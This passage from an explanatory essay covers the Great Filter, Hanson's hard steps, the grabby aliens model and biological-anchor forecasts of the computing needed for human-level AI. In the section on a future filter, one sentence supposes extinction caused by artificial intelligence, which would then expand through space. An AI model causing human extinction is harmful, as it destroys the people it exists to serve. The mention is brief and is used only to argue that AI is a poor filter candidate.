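6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where we are now
9. An explosion of colonisation

Complex cognition and animal tool use belong to step 7. Human-level intelligence and then a technological civilisation develop between steps 7 and 8. The list omits nervous systems, which come between steps 6 and 7.

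Hanson noticed that brains had grown in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out. He inferred that if large brains required a hard step, it happened at least 300 million years ago, before the two lineages split. He suggested alternatively that the last hard step gave mammals but not birds a potential for language.

### Dividing a filter of fixed size

Hanson's rough list has eleven improbable steps, including getting the right planet and not destroying ourselves. If each has a 1 per cent chance on average, all eleven happen around only one star in 10²², which is rare enough to explain why we see no civilisations expanding through space.

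Probabilities multiply, so their powers of ten add, and we can treat the filter as 22 powers of ten to divide among four stages. In the table, we first divide them equally. We then suppose, as in the previous section, that at least one planet in ten gets from simple nervous systems to complex cognition, and divide the rest equally among the other three stages.

| Stage | Powers of ten before considering clever animals | Powers of ten afterwards |
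|---|---|---|
| Dead matter to simple nervous systems | 5.5 | 7 |
| Simple nervous systems to complex cognition | 5.5 | 1 |
| Complex cognition to technological civilisation | 5.5 | 7 |
| Technological civilisation to visible expansion | 5.5 | 7 |

On these figures, learning about crows and dolphins reduces a civilisation's chance of expanding from about one in 320,000 to one in 10 million.

*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a blog post that applies convergent evolution to the Great Filter, argues that most of the remaining improbability probably lies in a single stage. Suppose we initially give each of the four stages a 25 per cent chance of being that one. If the existence of clever animals rules out the second stage, the other three rise to 33 per cent each. The timing of our own success, discussed earlier, was about 24 times as probable without a hard step after complex cognition as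 with one. Including that evidence leaves 49 per cent for the first stage, 2 per cent for the third and 49 per cent for the future.

How alarming that result is depends on the initial probabilities. Someone who initially gave the origin of life 85 per cent and each of the other stages 5 per cent would end up with only 5.5 per cent for the future. Those initial probabilities would be reasonable, because estimates of how often life begins vary by hundreds of powers of ten, so the origin of life alone could account for the whole filter.

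The post's case for ruling out the second stage also depends on intelligence lying on something like a single scale, which is doubtful. The post assumes that the last common ancestor of humans and dolphins, a small mammal, was less intelligent than an octopus. If evolution easily gets from a worm to an octopus, and from that mammal to a dolphin, it should easily get from a worm to a dolphin. But an octopus's brain may not be a stage on the way to a dolphin's. Without the evidence from octopuses, a large part of the filter could still lie in the evolution of the early vertebrate brain. The post's own view is that it lies earlier still, before central nervous systems evolved.

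### Why an easy past is bad news

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* simplifies the filter to two probabilities. One is the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, and the other is the chance that such a civilisation expands between galaxies. With a filter of fixed size F,

p(develops) × p(expands) = F

Suppose F, the fraction of stars that produce an expanding civilisation, is one in 10²². If only one star in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation like ours, such a civilisation could have a 1 per cent chance of expanding. If one star in 10¹⁰ does, the chance is only one in a trillion.

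Hanson therefore thinks that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. If life had begun independently on Mars, for example, the earliest steps would look easy, and fewer past steps could explain why we see no signs of life elsewhere in the universe. Clever animals on Earth are bad news for the same reason, though they are evidence about fewer of the steps.

A future filter would have to stop nearly every civilisation permanently, so an ordinary collapse could not be the filter. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's example of Rome, whose fall set Europe back by perhaps a thousand years, a trivial delay for a civilisation that might last millions. Even if war or ecological disaster destroyed all but one in a million civilisations, that would explain only six of the 22 powers of ten. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* argues that extinction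 caused by artificial intelligence is also a poor candidate, because the AI itself would probably expand through space.

### Grace's argument from SIA

Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers, makes a future filter more likely. Her diagram, which Hanson explains in *Very Bad News* on Overcoming Bias, shows three possible worlds with three planets each. Only one planet reaches our stage if the filter comes before life or between life and intelligence, but all three do if it comes between intelligence and colonisation. If the three worlds seem equally likely at first, SIA gives the world with the late filter a probability of three in five, because it contains three of the five planets where we might be.

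The shift is much larger with realistic numbers. With F fixed, the number of civilisations at our stage is proportional to 1/p(expands). Suppose we initially think our chance of expanding is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a million. SIA then makes one in a million 100,000 times as likely as one in ten. Hanson, who accepts SIA, wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival.

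For someone who accepts SIA, evidence from clever animals adds little, because SIA already implies that the steps behind us were easy. Grace also claims, in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that SSA and Neal's method generally point towards a larger future filter. But SSA does so only with some reference classes. If the class includes our descendants, the result is much like the Doomsday Argument, whereas if it includes only civilisations at our stage, our existence is no evidence about what comes next.

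Anyone who rejects SIA for its presumptuousness can reject Grace's conclusion for the same reason. It is also possible to accept SIA and still dispute the conclusion. *SIA won't doom you* points out that the result depends on the prior, and gives an example in which SIA raises the probability of an early filter from 10 to 12 per cent. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage, and a late filter is only one possible explanation for there being many. A universe with an early filter could have just as many if it had enough extra planets.

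Simulations are a more serious problem for the argument. If expanding civilisations create vast numbers of simulated people like us, SIA favours worlds where some civilisations do expand, and suggests that we are probably in a simulation. That conclusion is no easier to believe, but it removes the support for a future filter.

### Could expansion be impossible or invisible?

If nobody can travel between the stars, we don't need a disaster to explain why nobody has arrived. Hanson accepts that space between the stars may be harsher than we realise, in which case humanity could survive for a very long time but never leave the Solar System. He notes that a slower maximum speed of travel would leave a smaller filter to explain. Still, he thinks small self-reproducing machines could probably make the journey, and they would need to succeed only once.

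Civilisations may also be expanding without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without capturing the starlight of whole galaxies. If so, seeing no frontier would be much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. The paper accepts that civilisations that use most of a galaxy's energy are rare or absent.

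There is some evidence that the evolution of intelligence is part of the Great Filter. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes a 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies. A civilisation that used much of its galaxy's starlight would give off waste heat, and the survey found none using more than 85 per cent. A civilisation that used much less could have escaped detection.

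Hanson's best answer is that quietness would have to be nearly universal. Settlers who use more resources should outgrow those who use fewer, and a single conspicuous group would break the silence. He makes the same objection to the "zoo hypothesis", on which aliens deliberately leave us alone. They would have to stop every dissenter from signalling to us, and the energy of one star might power an intermittent signal in a very narrow frequency band that we could detect from anywhere in the universe. These are good reasons to doubt that invisibility explains everything, but they depend on our ideas about competition holding for civilisations far more advanced than ours.

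### How little have we searched?

Some scientists think we don't need a filter to explain the silence, because we have hardly looked. In 2018 Jason Wright, one of Mills's co-authors, and two colleagues estimated how much of the possible range of places, frequencies and kinds of signal past radio searches had covered. They likened the fraction to the volume of a hot tub relative to that of Earth's oceans.

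We can infer very little from the failure to find a signal, because searches have covered so little. Suppose our galaxy has 10,000 civilisations sending signals, and past searches had a one in a million chance of detecting each. There would be a 99 per cent chance of having found none. Searches for alien artefacts are even less advanced. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for them in photographs of the Moon, and describes this kind of search as underdeveloped.

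This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from the lack of radio signals that there are no other civilisations, but a weaker one to Hanson, whose argument is about civilisations that would already be here. If one had dismantled Jupiter, we would know without a radio telescope. Small colonies among the asteroids would be harder to notice, and a colony on Earth hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no trace. But Hanson expects that if a disaster destroyed one colony, others would soon try again.

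### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the simple argument from silence with a model of how civilisations spread. In this model, "grabby" civilisations expand at the same speed in every direction until they meet each other. They visibly change the regions they control and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there.

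The model is meant to explain why we arose so early in the universe's history. If intelligence requires several hard steps and can evolve around long-lived red dwarfs, most civilisations should arise there, far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 per cent of civilisations would arise as early as ours. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival, because civilisations like ours could arise only before grabby ones had filled the universe.

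In any small region, the chance that a grabby civilisation has begun by time t is

(t / k)ⁿ

provided that no other has arrived first. The model has three parameters: n, k and the speed of expansion.

| Parameter | What the estimate is based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power (n) | The number of hard steps in the Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale (k) | Today's date, treated as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation | Known to within a factor of about two |
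| Speed | The absence of visible alien regions in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

The estimate of k does not assume that we will become grabby. Hanson and colleagues compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, even if you never jump.

The estimate of speed relies on a selection effect. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if a civilisation began a billion light years away and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, its frontier would reach us 9 billion years after we could first see it. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, that gap would be only about 110 million years. If grabby civilisations are common but we see none, they probably expand fast.

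Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Grabby civilisations arise about once per million galaxies, or roughly once per 10¹⁴ stars, since an average galaxy in this count has about 100 million stars. On this estimate, the filter is much weaker than one in 10²², because distant civilisations can expand for a long time before their light reaches us. If the evolution of complex cognition accounts for one power of ten, the other stages together account for 13 rather than 21.

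The model doesn't determine how to divide them, but it does imply that anyone who expects even one other civilisation in the history of our galaxy must accept that fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations becomes grabby. Anyone who expects one to be active now must accept that fewer than one in 10 million does, even if civilisations last for a million years.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's report rebuilt the model and got conflicting answers from different anthropic assumptions. Under SIA, it is almost certain that many grabby civilisations will arise in the region of the universe that we could ever affect. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA with civilisations at our stage as the reference class, but the report finds about an 85 per cent chance under this assumption that none will arise in that region. The difference from Hanson and colleagues' conclusion depends largely on whether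 planets around long-lived stars are suitable for advanced life. If they aren't, we may not be early, and we don't need a deadline to explain why we appeared when we did.

Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out those planets assumes that advanced life must follow a path much like ours. Their objection is reasonable, but we have no example of another path. Their estimate of n also assumes that there were hard steps, and Mills and colleagues dispute that there were any. And if grabby civilisations change their regions only subtly, we can't infer their speed from an apparently empty sky. In that case, Hanson and colleagues suggest, astronomers could look for the borders of those regions, which should appear as long circular arcs.

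## How do AI forecasts use evolution to estimate computing needs?

Natural selection produced human-level intelligence by trial and error. If engineers could repeat that search on computers, the amount of computing it required would be an upper limit on the amount needed to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI), because they could use the search if they found no more efficient method. The limit depends on how hard intelligence is to evolve, since a search that usually fails may need many repetitions.

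AI forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

### Counting neurons

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They assumed that engineers could skip most of what evolution did. For example, engineers could leave out the world's more than 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, because computers run on electricity and don't need the chemistry that powers a cell. Testing each candidate is usually the part of an artificial search that takes the most computing. Here that probably means simulating a brain as it develops and learns, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons.

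There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has about 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, to get 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

The result depends on how much detail the simulation needs. The table multiplies 10²⁵ neurons by the computing power needed to simulate each one, and then by a billion to run a billion years of evolution in one year.

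| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed required (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifies whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical activity | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | About 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a mistake. It would mean simulating each neuron with only one operation every 17 minutes, whereas the least demanding model they describe uses about one per second. The lower figure should be 10³⁴.

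The correction strengthens their conclusion that even another century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, supercomputers would take about 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOP/s, about 120 to reach 10³⁴, and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴.

### The 2020 evolution anchor

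The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), roughly, AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes her method as treating the brain as a proof of concept, so whatever computation "trained" the brain should be enough to train a general intelligence. The brain's training could mean several things, so she compared six hypotheses. One of them, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

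Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that our average ancestor performed about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny roundworm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which implies 10⁴ FLOP/s each. A billion years is very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

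10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's estimate is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, once we convert their speed into a total. A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. If we used the printed figure of 10³¹ FLOP/s instead, the two estimates would seem to differ by a factor of about 300. Cotra's figure is low if the details of each neuron matter, because Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed simulation would need about 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

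In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed criticisms of the anchor and tried a different method based on the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. They suggest an alternative upper limit of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra's figure is less than six times as large.

Cotra thought that building transformative AI would probably take less computation than this. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent, compared with a combined 65 per cent for three hypotheses about scaling up neural networks. Her lifetime anchor counts only the computation that one human brain performs while it matures. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP, before any adjustment for how efficiently engineers can imitate a brain. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that learning is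 the main part of producing intelligence on the lifetime anchor, whereas on the evolution anchor the main part is finding a brain that can learn so well.

Evolution also affects the neural-network hypotheses. Cotra's formula for them is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation a model performs in each second of its own experience. H, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model is better than another. K × P^α is the number of such trials that a model with P adjustable values needs. One of her examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and 3 billion adjustable values, training it would take

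10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Natural selection may have needed a whole generation to separate better learners from worse ones. If training an AI to learn efficiently also requires such long trials, H could be months or years. Raising H from a second to a year multiplies the computation required by about 30 million. This is the main reason Cotra's median estimates for the neural-network hypotheses range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. For example, people can reward a model immediately for behaviour they know will be useful later.

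### What if evolution was lucky?

The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is the cost of one history on one planet, so it makes no allowance for luck. If each run succeeds with probability p, engineers who start again after every failure need 1/p runs on average, and the expected cost is

10⁴¹ / p

If general intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, repeating the search with the failures included would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list the same figure as the upper end of an adjustment for luck suggested by the forecaster Ege Erdil. If general intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as under Hard Intelligence, no conceivable computer could repeat the search. We can't rule this out from our own existence without an assumption such as SIA, because of the selection effect discussed earlier.

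However, p covers only the steps from neurons to human-level intelligence, so it is not the chance that a planet with life produces a civilisation. The improbability of the origin of life or of complex cells does not add to the computing needed, and neither does the path from human-level intelligence to radio telescopes. Starting with neurons assumes that simulated neurons have whatever made real ones useful. Shulman and Bostrom note that current models of neurons, though often successful, could still have subtle imperfections that matter.

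The evidence from clever animals therefore helps us estimate p. If at least one in ten planets with simple nervous systems goes on to evolve complex cognition, the difficulty of that step multiplies the expected computation by at most ten. Any larger factor must come from the step between complex cognition and human-level intelligence, unless the other animals' brains are too different from our ancestors' to be a fair test.

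Even if the last step to human-level intelligence is very improbable, engineers could save copies of their simulation along the way and repeat only that step. Suppose reaching something like an ape is easy, but only one such lineage in a million goes on to human-level intelligence. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million people. Even if our lineage always had that many members, each with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their brains would have performed only about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees. Repeating that stretch a million times would take 2 × 10⁴² FLOP, which is 50,000 times less than repeating the whole history a million times.

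This leaves out the computation needed to simulate the other animals around the apes. It also fails if the apes in the saved copy have a dead-end brain design, because the engineers would then have to go back further. But being able to restart from a saved copy means that a late barrier matters much less to this estimate than to estimates of how many planets have civilisations, since evolution on a planet can't be restarted that way.

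### Is 10⁴¹ FLOP too high or too low?

Evolution is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. It also selects for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. As explained earlier, the drawbacks of a cleverer brain can also outweigh its benefits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could avoid much of this waste, for example by setting a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. They say that no one knows how much computing this would save, and that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

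The range is so wide that we can learn little from the estimate about the minimum computation such a search would need. Savings of 15 powers of ten would reduce 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10²⁶, which companies already use to train a single model. Savings of 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which a laptop can perform in a few hours. Large savings are plausible, but savings at the top of this range are hard to believe, at least if simple models of neurons are good enough. Researchers have run evolutionary algorithms for decades with far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP and have never produced anything like a mind.

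Sempere points out that the anchor counts only what happens inside brains, so simulating an environment could increase the computation the search needs. Ignoring the environment is reasonable for the neural-network hypotheses, because storing text or running a simple video game takes few resources compared with training a large model. But animals evolved in a world with weather, food and predators. The anchor's average animal performs only 10⁴ FLOP/s, so if simulating the world took 10⁷ FLOP/s per animal, the whole simulation would need about 1,000 times as much computation as the brains alone.

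Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating a physically exact world would take an infeasible amount of computing, but doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. Abstract puzzles might select for reasoning more directly. They also consider using robots in the real world, which would make simulation unnecessary but could take millions of years. Nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce general intelligence. The unknown amount of computing needed for the environment is therefore a good reason not to treat 10⁴¹ as a firm upper limit.

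*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a problem that more computation would not solve. Engineers need a set of possible designs that they can search efficiently and that includes at least one capable of general intelligence. Evolution had such a set in the bodies and brains that DNA can build. Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify an equivalent for computers. If engineers searched the wrong set, they could use 10⁴¹ FLOP and find nothing. They could try to copy biological development closely enough to inherit evolution's set of designs, but that would probably make the simulation require more computation.

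### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), an AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He compares computation with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to help, and he argues that they use computation just as differently.

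In his view, the computation needed for human-level AI depends on how much engineers know about building minds. We can't learn from biology how fast that knowledge will grow, or how much computation engineers will need at each level of knowledge.

He also argues that estimates based on evolution are predictably too high. He recalls someone calculating in about 2006 that evolution had used around 10⁴³ operations, a figure he considered absurdly large even then. Repeating evolution appealed to people mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so they were likely to find a method that needed less computation as they learned more. They have since done so, and developers now train neural networks mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's values in whatever direction reduces its errors.

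This is a strong argument against using 10⁴¹ FLOP as a best guess, but a much weaker one against using that figure as an upper limit, since an upper limit is supposed to be too high. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because repeating evolution would be a way to build a mind, however impractical, while supplying 20 watts is not. The objections about luck, environments and the set of designs are more damaging to the upper limit, because they suggest that 10⁴¹ FLOP might not be enough.

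### Comparing the forecast with events

GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote her report, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure, but about 14 powers of ten below the evolution anchor. If training human-level AI takes a similar amount of computation, engineers will have needed only a tiny fraction of the computation that animal brains performed.

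According to *Biological Anchors*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040. In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

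Alexander thinks most of the model held up well. Progress since 2020 has come largely from using more computation, as Cotra expected, and she was nearly right about how fast spending would grow and prices would fall. Yudkowsky expected a paradigm shift to make such calculations obsolete, but Alexander notes that this has not happened.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch's figure was 3.0 times. Over five years, those rates compound to improvements of about 4-fold and 243-fold. Training runs also grew somewhat faster than expected. Together, these changes made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year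 instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Alexander thinks she made this error because matching an old program had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced systems could still improve a lot.

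Yudkowsky had questioned the same assumption. He argued that if the computation needed for a task halved every two or three years, researchers could have matched any 2021 result with 2006 techniques and only about 50 times as much computation as the 2021 result used. He thought this was clearly false, because the techniques behind modern neural networks barely existed in 2006. He was right that the model understated the value of new ideas, though so far those ideas have made neural networks more efficient rather than replaced them.

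With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030. This shows how sensitive such models are to growth rates, but it doesn't confirm their estimates of the computation needed, which will remain untested until someone builds human-level AI.

The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. Alexander reports that the forecast hardly changes if we drop all the anchors except a human-sized neural network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's inputs multiply to 10⁴¹.)

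### What forecasters use now

Forecasters have largely moved from biology to measurements of AI systems. Epoch AI's *Direct approach* criticises Cotra's model because its many adjustable parts produce a very broad range of estimates. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses scaling laws, which describe how a neural network's errors decrease as developers train it with more computation, to set a limit on how much computation transformative AI would need. Others extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Alexander reports the AI Futures team's guess that systems will begin serious self-improvement once they can handle tasks that take a person a few weeks to a few months.

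The evolution anchor now serves mainly as a rough upper limit for people who doubt that current methods will be enough. Even forecasters who use biological anchors may give it little weight. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who gave it a weight of 3 per cent.

This upper limit is also still far away. If the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP about 26 years after September 2025. If each simulated history had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing general intelligence, and engineers had to repeat the whole history for each attempt, that would add about 11 years. Better algorithms could shorten the wait, but nobody knows whether improvements in training language models would also reduce the computing needed to simulate evolution. Growth at this rate also depends partly on companies spending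 more each year, which they can't do indefinitely.

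## Does rarity in evolution mean difficulty in engineering?

Even if nobody ever has enough computing power to repeat evolution, clever animals may be evidence that engineers can build clever machines. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared building intelligent machines with achieving flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should make us similarly confident that AI is possible.

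Moravec argued that evolution and engineers search for designs in much the same way. Suppose a device has 100 parts, each with ten possible forms. Testing every combination would take 10¹⁰⁰ trials. Dividing the device into ten modules of ten parts and perfecting one module at a time would take only 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ trials, plus some work to plan how the modules fit together. Evolution built animals in stages like this, from proteins to cells to organs, and engineers also work in stages. He concluded that evolution is unlikely to have produced anything too difficult for our technology to build.

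Chalmers (2010) made the argument more explicit in *The Singularity*. He argued that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can probably produce it too, within centuries. Evolution had no foresight, whereas engineers can use their intelligence to search much faster. But he accepted that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck".

Shulman and Bostrom divide the evolutionary argument for human-level AI into two claims. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, which we can't infer just from our own existence. The second is that if evolution didn't need such luck, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build human-level AI. The whole argument depends on this second claim because it connects biology to technology. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it assumes some optimism about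 engineers, which needs evidence from outside evolution. Too much optimism would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary, since sufficiently clever engineers could build human-level AI even if intelligence was extremely hard to evolve.

The second claim is plausible. If a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, even an unintelligent search can follow it. But human-level intelligence may be easy to engineer even if it rarely evolves, because many causes of rarity in nature don't affect engineers.

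### Four causes of rarity

| Why human-level intelligence might rarely evolve | Does this hinder engineers? |
|---|---|
| Workable designs are hard to find | Yes, unless engineers have a better way to search |
| Large brains cost animals too much | Much less, because engineers can supply more energy |
| Natural selection for intelligence is weak | No, because engineers can choose intelligence as their goal |
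| Preconditions such as complex cells or hands are missing | No, because engineers don't need to evolve them |

Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on one living planet in a billion. If missing preconditions account for a factor of a million, the drawbacks of intelligence and weak selection for it account for a factor of 100, and the search for a workable brain accounts for a factor of ten, then only the factor of ten applies to engineers. If the search accounts for all of the rarity, the full factor of a billion applies to them. The rarity estimates discussed earlier don't separate these causes, so we can't use them directly to predict how hard AI will be.

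Selection for intelligence can be weak even among animals that would benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom note that in a very dangerous environment, most animals die before extra learning ability helps them. Useful changes then spread slowly, which delays any later changes that build on them. They also doubt that the features of the Earth's geology that helped intelligence evolve correspond to any serious problem for AI designers.

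A design that evolution can hardly ever find may still be easy for engineers. Natural selection can't plan ahead, so each intermediate stage usually has to be useful, but engineers can keep working on a useless prototype. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) makes this point against a similar essay by Moravec: "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Engineers would face the full difficulty only if workable designs are so rare that any practical search would miss them.

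### Flight and the wheel

Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and engineers eventually achieved it too. Moravec thought the main obstacle had been weak engines. With enough power, even a crude aircraft can fly, and engineers can then improve it by experiment. Engineers also didn't need to copy flapping wings or feathers. Flight fits the claim that engineers can match what evolution does repeatedly, but people watched birds for thousands of years before building aircraft that could fly. We therefore can't infer much about how soon we will build something from knowing that it is possible.

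Wheels are extremely rare in nature but easy to build, at least for people who already have suitable tools. No animal has wheels that turn freely on an axle, although some bacteria swim by rotating a tail-like filament. A large living wheel would need nourishment, but blood vessels connecting it to the body would twist as it turned. A partly evolved wheel would be of little use to an animal, and a complete one would work badly on rough ground. Engineers can make the wheel and axle separately, replace worn parts and build roads.

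Whether intelligence resembles the wheel depends on why it is rare. The comparison is good if apes and crows stopped short of human-level intelligence because bigger brains gave them no net reproductive advantage, but misleading if they stopped because very few arrangements of neurons can support human thought.

### How the two searches differ

Natural selection changes how common genomes are, according to how many offspring the organisms that carry them leave. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's parameters, which set the strength of its connections, to improve its score on an objective that developers choose.

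The two processes have more in common mathematically than this suggests. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both as special cases of

change = M × f + b + noise

Here f is the slope, which measures how much performance improves as a trait or parameter changes. M rescales the step, and b covers other influences such as momentum from earlier steps. For natural selection on a single trait, M is the trait's variance in the population. Suppose running speed has a variance of 4 and each extra unit of speed raises relative fitness by 0.05. If offspring inherit their parents' speed exactly, average speed rises by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 units per generation. If every animal runs at the same speed, the variance is zero and selection can't change the average speed.

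*Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes an even closer link. Researchers have shown that one class of evolutionary algorithm becomes equivalent, in the limit, to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of the data at each step. But this algorithm doesn't track how traits vary together, so it can't reproduce more refined training methods.

These similarities don't show that intelligence is equally easy to find by either method. Frank stresses that his law is a mathematical description of change, not an empirical hypothesis. We can't use it to determine whether a path of improvements leads to human-level intelligence, and without such a path, a search that follows slopes can fail.

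The main practical difference between engineering and evolution is how much work it takes to find the slope, meaning how performance changes with each parameter. Engineers who tested changes to a billion parameters separately would need about a billion trials for each step. Gradient methods instead calculate the slope for every parameter at once, with only a few times as much computation as running the network. In natural selection, the only evidence of the slope is differences in survival and reproduction, which also depend on disease, weather and luck.

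Evolution changes the genome, and the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information. That is far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution had to find a brain that could learn. Training sets the connections of an artificial network directly, and in that respect it resembles both evolution and an individual's lifetime of learning.

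Brains and machines do sometimes arrive at similar designs. Solé and Seoane point to Rent's rule, which describes how many connections join a block of N units to the rest of a network:

C = k × Nᵖ

Here k is the average number of connections per unit, and p is between 0 and 1. Both brains and computer chips follow a rule of this form, apparently because both must pack many connections into a small space. This is good evidence that engineers and evolution can find the same solution to a wiring problem, though it doesn't show that they will find the same solution for reasoning.

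### Kosoy's easy and hard modules

Rarity in evolution would imply difficulty in engineering if evolution had found a design that is extremely hard for any search to find. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests that human intelligence may be such a design. She conjectures that the difficulty of finding a highly intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, human intelligence evolved through an extraordinary accident. Observers whose existence depends on such an accident would find it in their own past, however unlikely it was.

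This seems to conflict with the quick and apparently smooth evolution of humans from apes. Kosoy's answer is that human intelligence has two modules. Ordinary natural selection can improve the easy module, while the hard module contains most of the complexity and arises by luck:

1. An early version of the easy module works with a crude substitute for the hard module, which solves a limited range of problems.
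2. The true hard module appears by chance and replaces the substitute.
3. Natural selection quickly adapts the easy module to make better use of it.

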